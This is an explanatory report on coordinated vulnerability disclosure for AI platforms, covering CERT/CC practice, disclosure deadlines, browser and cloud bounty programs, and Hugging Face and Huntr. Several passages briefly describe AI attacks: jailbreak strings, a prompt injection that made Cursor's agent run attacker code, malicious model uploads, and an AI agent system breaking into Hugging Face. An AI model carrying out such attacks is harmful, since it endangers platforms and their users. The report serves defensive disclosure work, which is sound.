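# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure at model hubs, inference providers and AI evaluation platforms

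## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and who takes part in it on an AI platform?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and publishing the details only after a fix exists or an agreed deadline has passed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has arranged such disclosures since 1988, mostly for conventional software. CVD now also has to cover the sites where people store AI models, the companies that run models for customers, and the services that test models.

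In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Design decisions, bad configurations and unexpected interactions between two systems can count, as well as programming mistakes. CERT/CC reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that everyone who knows about the vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when no one needs to do anything more or tell anyone else.

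### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher is testing a small company's program for unpacking compressed archives. She builds an archive that makes the program overwrite files elsewhere on the computer, which would let an attacker plant software there. She is the finder. CERT/CC calls the person who contacts the company the reporter, since that is sometimes somebody else, but here she is both. She decides to tell the company privately rather than publish at once or do nothing.

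The company is the vendor, the party that created or maintains the product. Volunteers who maintain a free library are vendors too. A useful report gives the exact version, how she found the flaw, what an attacker could gain, and any date she has already committed to, such as a conference talk. It also includes a proof of concept, which is code or instructions that demonstrate the problem.

Where she sends it depends on what the company has set up. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is a published channel with rules for receiving reports, and it pays nothing. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. Either may include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. This promise matters because a history of legal threats against finders is one of the reasons CERT/CC gives that a product may have few publicly known flaws.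 Programs also differ on what a researcher may publish afterwards, so it helps to read the terms before sending a report. HackerOne, in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, offers the companies whose bounties it hosts a choice of settings. Under the standard setting, the program and researcher coordinate publication once the report is closed. The limited setting adds conditions, and under the "undeclared" setting the program claims no standard process.

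The company acknowledges the report quickly and then triages it. It starts with a fairly shallow check of whether the report contains enough to act on and describes a vulnerability. If so, the company ranks it against its other work by severity, likelihood of attack and possible damage. Its engineers then look for the root cause and write a fix. CERT/CC warns vendors against fixing only what the proof of concept triggers. Here, such a fix would block the researcher's archive but not a slightly different one. The researcher may test the patch before its release.

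While the engineers work, both sides agree to keep the flaw secret for a period called the embargo. The embargo is more likely to break as more people join it and as it gets longer. CERT/CC treats evidence that attackers are already using the flaw as a strong reason to publish sooner.

Before publication, the flaw needs a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Each CVE record is a public, numbered entry that identifies one vulnerability, so that administrators and vendors can be sure they mean the same one. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may issue these numbers for a defined set of products, and many vendors are CNAs for their own software. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to issue a number. If the flaw is already public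 and that CNA refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to number it.

On the agreed day, the company releases the patch with an advisory, a notice that explains the problem and how to get the fix. The researcher publishes her own account the same day, after each side has read the other's draft. The CVE record should follow within 24 hours and must follow within 72. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score. The company usually credits the researcher in the advisory. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an earlier edition, barred names from the record's prose description but allowed them in a separate credits field. If the program doesn't pay, credit may be all the researcher gets. Users still have to install the patch,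 and CERT/CC calls anyone responsible for doing so a deployer.

If a company doesn't respond for about two weeks, CERT/CC suggests turning to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how CERT/CC acts in that role. CERT/CC first tries to verify the report, and it may decline the case because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and starts a waiting period, 45 days by default. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream vendors, the companies that build the flawed product into their own, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes. The researcher may still publish on her own at any time.

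### Why there is a deadline

Security researchers and software companies argued about vulnerability disclosure long before AI platforms existed. Some vendors, and some finders, prefer full secrecy. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, they want to protect trade secrets and avoid bad press, and they hope attackers will not discover unannounced flaws. Little data exists on how well secrecy works, because the flaws stay hidden. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, took a milder position in 2001. According to Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Culp called the publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy" and held that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves.

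Advocates of full disclosure want every detail of a flaw published immediately, often including working attack code. Customers can then judge their own risk and press the vendor for a fix, and other researchers can check the finding. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, argues in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that a flaw hurts a program's users far more than it hurts the company that sells it, so the company has little reason to spend money fixing a flaw the public doesn't know about. In his account, companies ignored private reports, dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details, and began to patch routinely only when researchers published everything.

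In coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the vendor time to fix a vulnerability but can still publish it. Schneier accepts this arrangement but thinks it works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. The practice used to be called "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC dropped that term because vendors called publication without a patch irresponsible, and finders said the same of slow patching. In its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, OpenSSF prefers "coordinated" because at least two parties have to work together.

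Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" (CVD) in a narrow sense, for an arrangement in which the vendor alone decides when to publish. Its researchers worked that way for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then adopted a fixed deadline, usually 90 days, after which it publishes with or without a patch. The deadline gives vendors a reason to act sooner, when they could otherwise leave their users to bear the consequences of delay. This policy still counts as CVD in the broader sense used by CERT/CC, which also sets a publication deadline.

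Project Zero reports that, from its founding to July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% of its reported flaws under deadline. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, without a comparison group, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over others that carry no deadline. Part of the gain may therefore come from delaying other fixes, which helps users less than the percentages suggest.

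Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using data they compiled from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, they estimated that when an unpatched flaw becomes public, the chance of a patch at any given moment rises by nearly two and a half times. That estimate measures the effect of actual publication, though, while a deadline works mostly through the prospect of publication.

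Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can also harm people. Help Net Security, in *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, reported an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Attackers gained a head start when exploit code came out before the patch, and the early release created no sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. Arora and colleagues studied public information about flaws in general, while this analysis studied working attack code, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. Because the analysis included only flaws that attackers had exploited, it cannot show how often early publication does no harm.

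In its defence, Project Zero argues that its typical report describes only one of the flaws an attacker would need to chain together, so an attacker able to do the rest of the work could probably have managed without the report. It concedes that attackers do wait for the easy cases, such as design flaws and logic errors that need little further development. A 0-day advisory, which describes a flaw with no fix, is more dangerous in these cases.

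A deadline also depends on the vendor agreeing that the flaw exists and is theirs. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the report with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. With an AI platform, finders often have trouble working out who the vendor is in the first place.

### What an AI platform exposes

A model hub is a site where anyone can upload and download model files, datasets and small applications; Hugging Face is the best-known. An inference provider runs models on shared machines for customers, who send text or images and receive the model's output. An evaluation platform is a service or software framework that runs tests on models and records the results. One company may well be all three, and for disclosure the type of business matters less than which of its parts contains the flaw. These parts can be grouped into four layers.

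| Layer | Model hub | Inference provider | Evaluation platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Website, accounts, storage | Shared machines, customer interface | Test servers, leaderboards |
| Open-source library | Code for downloading and loading models | Code for serving models | Code for running tests |
| Uploaded files | Models, datasets, applications | Models that customers bring | Submitted models and test sets |
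| Model behaviour | Output of the models in store | Output of the models on offer | Output of models under test or used as graders |

If a user of a hub changes one number in a web request and the server returns another company's private model, the flaw is in the hosted service. Only the hub's engineers can repair it, and they do so on their own machines, so nobody else has to install anything. CERT/CC describes such a company as both vendor and deployer. The repair can be fast, but it can also go unnoticed, and CERT/CC observes that flaws of this sort become public less often. They can still have CVE records. The 2024 rules provided a tag for products offered only as hosted services, and the current rules forbid a CNA from basing its decision to assign a CVE number solely on whether the product is in the cloud or uses AI.

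An open-source testing framework that researchers install on their own computers might open a page for viewing results and, by mistake, let anyone on the same network read it. The maintainers can correct the code in a day, but users are no safer until they download and install the update, a point Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, makes about devices. If a company has built the framework into its own product, its users may also have to wait for the company to adopt the new version. Advisories and CVE records, the older tools of disclosure, suit this layer best because thousands of people unknown to the maintainers need to learn that they should update. Products that share the vulnerable code also share one CVE number.

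The analogy with ordinary software works less well for uploaded files. For example, an attacker might upload a model under a name one letter away from a popular one, in a format that can run code when someone loads the file, and use that code to steal passwords. There is no patch to write, and only the attacker could correct the file. The hub can respond with a takedown, which removes the file or the account, but anyone who has already loaded the model must clean up their own machine. An embargo would mostly protect the attacker, who already knows about the file.

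CERT/CC calls software of this kind malware and distinguishes it from a vulnerability. The CVE Program likewise forbids CNAs to classify general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, though they may do so when someone has altered a legitimate product to make it malicious. A tampered copy of a well-known model could count as either general-purpose malicious code or an altered legitimate product.

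The fourth layer is the model's own behavior when everything around it works correctly. For example, a researcher using an inference provider might discover that a string of odd characters makes a model give instructions it normally refuses to give, and that the same string works on models from three other companies. The provider, which did not train any of these models, can filter requests or stop offering a model, but only each model's developer can retrain it. Nobody can retrain the copies that people have already downloaded.

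CERT/CC met an extreme form of this problem when it published a note on image classifiers and similar systems. Every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to its data, was vulnerable to inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. CERT/CC could not tell whom to notify, because the method's inventors had not deployed any classifiers and there was no list of the companies that had. CERT/CC concluded that a product's vendor may not be best placed to fix at least some flaws in machine learning.

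For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. AI researchers had repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that involved several developers. Often the report had to go to several places, each with its own form, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Even when a flaw involves only one model, the developer needs to know which version it was and how the finder accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside somebody else's product.

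Product makers are often no better able to help. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 48% of model providers had a disclosure program for AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. The study suggests this may be because many of those other vendors build on a model they do not control. It recommends that they either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use and where to report the flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a more centralised system, in which coordination centres would label each report and developers would subscribe to the labels for their own models.

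A single attack can also cross layers. Suppose a stranger's file exploits a bug in a loading library, and an inference provider loads that file on a machine where other customers' models are running. The hub can remove the file, the library's maintainers can patch the bug, and the provider can isolate its customers from one another. The CVE Program tells CNAs to number problems separately if they can be fixed independently, so the library bug and the provider's weak isolation could each get a CVE record while the file got none. The finder would have to write to three organisations and keep them all to one embargo. CERT/CC considers the involvement of several vendors a good reason to bring in a coordinator.

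## How do mature browser and cloud programs handle a report?

Browser makers have taken vulnerability reports from strangers for more than two decades. Mozilla began paying for reports of flaws in Firefox in 2004, and Google opened its reward programs in 2010. Browsers suit coordinated disclosure because one vendor controls the code and most copies update automatically. Cloud companies have more in common with inference providers, and outsiders see much less of how cloud companies repair flaws.

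### What counts as a flaw in Chrome

Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, almost any security bug in Chrome can qualify for a reward once it reaches a version that Google distributes to users or testers. Google discourages people from looking for bugs in newly written code because its own tools usually find them within days, and it pays nothing for bugs in code less than 48 hours old.

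Chrome also contains a lot of code that other people maintain, such as libraries for reading images. A flaw in one of these libraries is in scope if an attacker can reach it through Chrome. The finder should also report it to the library's maintainers, and she may get a smaller reward if she doesn't. Google wants her to be able to follow the fix and get credit for it, and does not want to pass reports along for her. AI platforms depend on outside libraries too, so their rules also have to cover whether flaws in those libraries are in scope and who reports them to the maintainers.

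Chrome's engineers give each flaw one of four ratings, defined in the *severity guidelines* of Chromium, the open-source project underneath the browser. A critical flaw lets an attacker read or change anything on the computer that the user could. A high-severity flaw lets the attacker run code as if it came from another website, or read that website's data. Medium flaws expose limited information or become harmful in combination with others, and low ones have extreme mitigating factors. A flaw that affects only Linux users keeps its full rating. A flaw that requires the user to do something implausible usually counts as an ordinary bug, as do most crashes.

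Chrome's engineers aim to get a patch to all users in under 30 days for a critical flaw and under 60 days for a high-severity one. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days or less at any severity. Two flaws that together let an attacker take over the computer may each have a lower rating, so a rating can understate the danger of a flaw that can be combined with others. This could easily happen with an attack that crosses several layers of an AI platform.

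A report has to contain enough evidence for engineers to reproduce the problem. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* asks for a small test case, numbered steps and the affected version. Only the first usable report of a bug earns a reward, so a finder who files an empty report to reserve her place can lose the reward to someone who later files a complete one. A finder may report the flaw first, so that engineers can start on the fix, and send a working exploit later, preferably within six weeks. Google pays nothing for a flaw that the finder sells to a broker. Chromium acknowledges that brokers may pay more, but argues that their money also buys the finder's silence about a flaw that someone may use against activists or dissidents.

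### What Google pays

Chrome opens each web page inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the browser with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker therefore usually needs one bug to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape it. A working set of such bugs is called a full chain and earns Google's highest rewards for Chrome.

Google cut most of the other Chrome rewards in spring 2026. The base reward for memory errors fell to $500, with more for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported complaints from researchers that some rewards were a tenth of their previous size. Google said it wanted to pay for proof that a bug exists, because AI had made long write-ups effortless and its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes.

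In October Google raised the base reward to $2,000. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) also lists new $2,000 rewards for medium-severity flaws that do not involve memory errors. A comparison with the March 2025 rates shows that the headline *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) is accurate, though the categories match only roughly because Google changed them in between.

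| What the finder demonstrates | March 2025 | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running code outside the sandbox | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 for a full chain |
| Controlled writing to memory outside the sandbox | Up to $90,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| A memory error outside the sandbox, shown by a crash | Up to $25,000 | $4,000 |

Google also offers a bonus for defeating MiraclePtr, a defence that stops attackers from exploiting one common kind of memory error. The bonus is up to $250,128, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. Google no longer treats the bugs that MiraclePtr neutralises as security flaws, so it doesn't pay for reports of them.

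The changes were meant to favour work that is difficult for automated tools, but building full chains may not stay difficult for them for long. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW earned the full amount in October for a chain its researchers built in six days with an OpenAI model.

Google paid more than 700 researchers a total of $17.1 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The total covers all Google's products, including Android and cloud services as well as Chrome, so it is a poor guide to what a smaller company would have to spend. Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 despite the lower individual rewards, according to the announcement quoted by Paganini (2026) in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Even a program with this much money can struggle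 with volume. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that Google had stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its separate program for open-source software.

### From the fix to the published details

Chrome downloads updates automatically, and Google has been releasing them more often. Since September 2026 it has released a new version every two weeks instead of every four (Keverenge, 2026, *Google puts Chrome updates on the fast track with its newest release*). *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates* (Lilly, 2026) describes a further move to two updates a week, along with work on patching the browser without disturbing open tabs.

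Each Chrome release comes with a public list of security fixes. Chrome Releases' *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notice for Chrome 156 on 20 October, announced 353 fixes. Its entries give the severity, CVE number, affected component, finder, report date and any reward. One entry credits OpenAI Codex Security with reporting a critical flaw in WebRTC, the component for live audio and video, five days before the notice. Chrome's team issues a CVE number when the fix ships, provided the flaw was exploitable and had reached the version ordinary users run.

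The full bug report stays private for longer. Most reports become public automatically 14 weeks after the engineers add the fix to Chromium's code. The team may wait longer if the bug is in a library that other projects also use and have not yet fixed. Companies that build their own browsers on Chromium can see reports earlier, because they have to ship the same fixes.

Because Chromium is open source, though, an attacker can read the fix as soon as it enters the public code, perhaps before Chrome's users have it. Writing for Google's Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI models have made this much more dangerous. She considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can turn a patch into an attack immediately. If she is right, fast updates provide most of the protection, and keeping the report secret for 14 weeks adds little. Secrecy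 still keeps a ready-made test case from attackers who lack the skill or tools to make their own.

Mozilla handles Firefox in much the same way. It rates flaws as critical, high, moderate or low, issues its own CVE numbers and publishes an advisory with each release. Its policy differs in letting the original reporter decide when a bug report becomes public, although Mozilla asks reporters to wait until users have the fix. Mozilla also groups many memory errors found by its own developers under a single CVE number. CVE counts are therefore a poor measure of which browser is safer, and the same caution applies to counts for AI platforms.

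### Cloud services, where customers have nothing to install

Cloud customers don't have to wait for an update to reach them, but researchers are in a harder position. Google tells Chrome researchers to attack only their own computers, but a cloud researcher has to test machines that belong to the provider and may hold other customers' data. She therefore depends much more on a safe harbor and clear limits. She should use accounts she controls and stop if she reaches anyone else's data.

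The researcher who reported the bug also can't inspect the fix. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor just to agree on whether a bug was fixed, and that this was especially difficult for code that vendors neither ship to users nor publish. Some vendors now switch off the affected feature instead of patching it, which makes it even harder to tell whether the bug is fixed.

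The big providers differ in what they offer finders. Google runs a cloud bounty and holds invitation-only events. At one in June 2025, researchers filed 130 reports on Google Cloud and earned $1.6 million, or about $12,300 a report. At a similar event on Google's AI products two months earlier, researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned just over $400,000, less than half as much per report. Microsoft has long paid for reports of flaws in its cloud platform, Azure. In December 2025 it extended its bounties to any critical flaw with a demonstrable effect on its online services, even if the faulty code belongs to a third party or an open-source project. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has relied on an unpaid disclosure program, run through HackerOne, and on public security bulletins.

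Customers of a cloud service sometimes have to act on a flaw even when they have no patch to install. In August 2021 researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could obtain the keys to thousands of other customers' databases in Azure's Cosmos DB service. Microsoft switched off the faulty feature within 48 hours. But any key an attacker had already copied would keep working until its owner replaced it, so Microsoft had to ask customers to do that. The flaw never got a CVE number.

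Cloud providers had a reasonable argument for leaving flaws in their services out of the CVE catalogue. Administrators use CVE records to find out which of their software needs updating. Once a provider repairs a cloud service, they have nothing to update, so a record of the flaw would only add to an already long list. Critics replied that customers need to know about the period before the repair, when someone could have read their data, and that nobody can compare providers whose flaws are not made public. Researchers at Wiz helped start a separate database of cloud flaws in 2022 to fill the gap.

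The critics have the better case for serious flaws. A CVE record would have given Cosmos DB customers a fixed, public reason to ask whether anyone had taken their keys, though they would still have needed the provider's logs or a direct warning to find out.

Cloud providers have moved toward what the critics wanted. In June 2024 Microsoft promised to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers have to act. Google Cloud made the same promise that November and marks these records with the CVE Program's tag for hosted services. Both promises cover only critical flaws, and each provider decides which flaws qualify. AWS also issues CVE numbers, typically for software that customers run themselves, such as its development tools. An inference provider that fixes a serious flaw on its own servers can follow any of these examples.

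### The deadlines that outsiders set

A vendor's own targets matter less when someone else decides the publication date. From 2021 until 13 November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then allowed another 30 days for users to install the patch. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the vendor has done. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

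For now, the change helps fast vendors. If a company fixed a flaw on day 47, publication came on day 77 under the old policy and comes on day 90 under the new one. A company that needs the full 90 days loses its extra month. The advantage for fast vendors will shrink as the deadline gets shorter.

Silvanovich gives two main reasons for the change. Attackers with AI tools are more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will still track whether vendors fix the flaws, but this will not affect the date.

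Vendors told Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The gradual timetable partly addresses both concerns. Vendors also worried that engineers would fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones from other finders, a problem that a shorter deadline could easily make worse. Project Zero hopes that the pressure will eventually lead vendors to fix every reported bug quickly.

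The team still gives the public early notice that a report exists. Under a trial that Willis announced in 2025, it began listing the vendor, the product and the date of each report about a week after contacting the vendor. Companies that build on the product then know they may soon have a patch to adopt.

The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the vendors. It gives vendors more time for a fix, 120 days. CERT/CC's default of 45 days is currently the shortest of the three.

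| Organisation | Role | Days before publication | Early notice and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Finds flaws itself | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Names the vendor and product early; publishes after 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; has made five exceptions in 12 years |
| Zero Day Initiative | Buys flaws and reports them | 120 | Publishes a limited advisory if the vendor has no fix and no good reason for the delay |
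| CERT/CC | Coordinates other people's reports | 45 | May publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw |

The same flaw could thus become public after 45, 90 or 120 days, depending on who reports it. Even Google may have trouble meeting the strictest of these limits for its own products. If Chrome's targets haven't changed by 2028, its engineers could meet them and still deliver a fix for a high-severity flaw up to a month after Project Zero publishes it. On AI platforms, hosted services would meet a 30-day limit more easily than open-source libraries, whose users have to install the fix themselves.

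### A checklist for AI platforms

Seven features of these programs are useful for judging an AI platform. They describe what a platform has promised in public, so a platform that does well on them may still leave reports unanswered. A low reward does not always mean a bad program, since AWS handled reports for years without a public bounty.

| Feature | What to look for on an AI platform | Example from browsers and cloud services |
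|---|---|---|
| Public scope | Which services, libraries and uploaded files a finder may report | Chrome accepts flaws in outside libraries if an attacker can reach them through the browser |
| Response times | Published targets for answering a report and delivering a fix | Chrome aims to deliver critical fixes in under 30 days and high-severity ones in under 60 |
| Safe harbor | A promise that covers tests on the platform's own servers, with clear limits | Cloud researchers use their own accounts and stay out of other people's data |
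| Rewards | Published amounts and the evidence needed to earn them | Chrome pays $2,000 as a base for memory errors and up to $250,000 for a full chain |
| Own CNA | The power to issue CVE numbers, and a rule for hosted services | Microsoft and Google Cloud number critical cloud flaws even if customers need not act |
| Advisories | Public notices with severity, affected product and credit to the finder | Chrome lists fixes with each release and opens most bug reports 14 weeks after the fix |
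| Deadline | A date after which the finder may publish without the platform's consent | Outside organisations currently wait between 45 and 120 days |

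## What channels, rules and rewards do AI platforms offer to people who find flaws?

More than a third of AI companies give finders nowhere to send a report, so they can't meet any of the items on that checklist. The figure comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of 264 AI vendors by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh. The study is the best overall picture of the field, though it covers chatbots and coding assistants as well as platforms.

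### What 264 vendors have put in writing

The researchers started from lists of products in nine categories by the market analyst Gartner. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, a standard file on a website that lists whom to contact about security flaws. They also searched three bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site. They sorted the results into bug bounties, VDPs and a separate group for vendors that gave only an address and a few lines of text.

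By this count, 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a VDP and 8% gave only a contact. The other 36%, or 96 companies, had no reporting channel. About a quarter of those 96 published some kind of security statement, but without a contact for reporting flaws.

Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those policies were also better in ways that have little to do with AI. Of these, 67% included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of policies that didn't mention AI, and 65% committed to response times, compared with 31%. This is most likely because companies with well-developed programs are also the ones that address AI. Adding a paragraph on AI to a weak policy would probably not make the company respond to reports any faster.

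The gap between types of company is much larger. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, compared with 8% of model providers. The researchers suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot or model. Their sorting method may also explain part of the gap. They classified each company by its most significant product, so a large company that sells both models and a data science platform counts as a model provider. That would leave smaller companies, with smaller security teams, in the platform category. The nine categories don't separate out model hubs or services that test models, so 68% is only a rough guide to the platforms this report covers.

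Vendors were most willing to accept reports of AI flaws defined by their result, such as unauthorised access to data. All nine policies that mentioned such access accepted reports of it. Only three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, accepted reports of them. Only 33 bounty programs published what they would pay for an AI flaw. Twenty offered the same amounts as for other flaws, nine offered more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four offered less.

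A study of policies can measure only what companies promise, not whether anyone reads the inbox, how often a company pays, or how long a fix takes. Some companies do more than they promise. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it patched one that let instructions hidden in a text make its agent run an attacker's code. Ten vendors had private programs whose rules outsiders can't read. The researchers may also have missed a contact at some of the 96 companies, although a finder who looked in the same places would have missed it too.

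Policies also change quickly. The study recorded 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, and companies have made important changes since. For example, the study classed OpenAI among the companies that accept AI issues only through an unpaid side channel, but OpenAI (2026) has since opened a public bounty for safety and abuse risks.

### Hugging Face: one email address and a private bounty

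In September 2026, Hugging Face's security.txt file contained an email address, a preference for English and a link for job applicants. It didn't use the standard's optional field for a link to a disclosure policy. It also included a joke for AI agents told to find vulnerabilities there, suggesting that they try for a high score on CyberGym, a public test of that skill, instead of hacking the company.

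Hugging Face's bug bounty is a private program on HackerOne, and finders must email the same address for an invitation, according to the most recent wording available for Transformers, the company's widely used library for running models.

A private program lets a company with a small security team choose which researchers it works with. But researchers can't check the scope, rewards or safe harbor until the company admits them. This is a minor inconvenience for someone who finds a bug in Transformers on her own laptop. If she suspects that one user can read another's private models, however, she would have to test that on Hugging Face's servers without knowing which tests the company allows.

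*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* is more favourable, listing Hugging Face among nine "active supporters" of AI reports. Part of its evidence is a line about watching for new kinds of threat, which it attributes to the company's policy. Nearly the same line appears in *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*, a page on the separate bounty platform Huntr, so the study may have credited Hugging Face with Huntr's rules.

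Until June 2026, people could report flaws in the Transformers library through Huntr, which paid for flaws found in open-source AI software. Huntr's *Spotlight on zpbrent* says the platform turned its focus to AI in September 2023 and made Transformers the target of its first AI bounty. Huntr still listed the library in May 2026, and its page *huggingface / transformers* gave a first-response time of nine days. Huntr did not take reports about live websites, so people had to report flaws in the hub itself to Hugging Face.

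In 2025 the Zero Day Initiative (2025) sent a report about Transformers through two channels, and neither led to a fix. A bounty program rejected the report as out of scope, and Hugging Face then closed it without changing anything.

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which could lead to new rules. In its notice about the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company asked people to send security concerns to the same email address. It also said that outside specialists were helping it review its security policies, but did not say whether the review included the bounty.

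On 3 September, the chip maker NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to use it, but he did not mention vulnerability reports. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026).

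If NVIDIA brings Hugging Face into its disclosure program, people who find flaws would get a public web form for reporting them. NVIDIA is already the largest contributor of open models to the hub and makes software for running models, so it would have several roles in some cases. That could make fixes easier to coordinate, but fewer outsiders would be in a position to check them.

### How Huntr handled a report

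Huntr was the closest thing open-source AI projects had to a shared bug bounty. The security company Protect AI ran it until July 2025, when Palo Alto Networks took it over. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* set out the process it used for open-source software.

To report a flaw to Huntr, a finder filled in a form and demonstrated the flaw on her own copy of the software. Only she, the project's maintainers and Huntr's staff could see the report. Huntr asked the maintainers to decide whether the flaw was real, and if they didn't respond, its staff would decide within 45 days. A valid report earned the finder a bounty and, where appropriate, the flaw got a CVE number.

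The next step was a patch, usually written by the maintainers, although the finder could offer one. Huntr paid whoever wrote the fix, which was a good idea because many of these maintainers are volunteers and most bounties pay only the finder. The report and any CVE record were due to become public 90 days after the finder submitted the form, but maintainers could ask for more time. If they had ignored the report at first, Huntr's own check could take 45 of those days, leaving half the time for the fix.

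Huntr could issue CVE numbers itself. OSV, an open database of software flaws, lists Huntr as the issuer of *CVE-2026-2611*, for a flaw in MLflow, a program that records experiments and tests on models. Huntr generally respected the wishes of maintainers who didn't want a CVE record, but could overrule them if a flaw put many users at significant risk. This spared volunteers some unnecessary paperwork, but also gave them a say in whether users would find their project's flaws in the public catalogue.

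Huntr's exclusions mattered a great deal for AI software. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run code. Huntr usually treated a report that a local library would open pickle files as information only, unless the software let remote users upload them. It also discouraged reports of flaws that attackers were unlikely to use.

Rewards varied between projects. In May 2026, Huntr's *ollama / ollama* listed a reward of $1,500 for a critical flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. A high-severity flaw earned $750, a medium one $125 and a low one $20. Huntr's *mlflow / mlflow* listed $0 at every level that month. Even Ollama's top reward was lower than Chrome's base reward of $2,000 for a memory error. Most of the reports on both Huntr pages were duplicates, which suggests that finders easily found the same bugs.

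### Why Huntr closed its open-source program

Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the remaining reports a month later. It said it would keep unprocessed reports private and pay nothing for them. A finder whose report was unprocessed therefore lost the chance of a bounty and the 90-day publication date, and had to contact the maintainers again herself. Huntr advised maintainers to move to other channels, such as private advisories on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code.

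Huntr's main reason for the change was the burden on maintainers of sorting through reports. In *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, Huntr also complains of triage delays, duplicate reports and arguments about severity. It now runs competitions in which people use prompts to make an AI agent do something forbidden. Software detects whether an attempt worked, and the best players win cash.

Huntr's competitions solve the triage problem because Huntr controls the target, such as a simulated stockbroker's assistant, and knows in advance what counts as success. But they don't replace the old program, because someone who finds a flaw in Transformers or Ollama can't report it through a competition.

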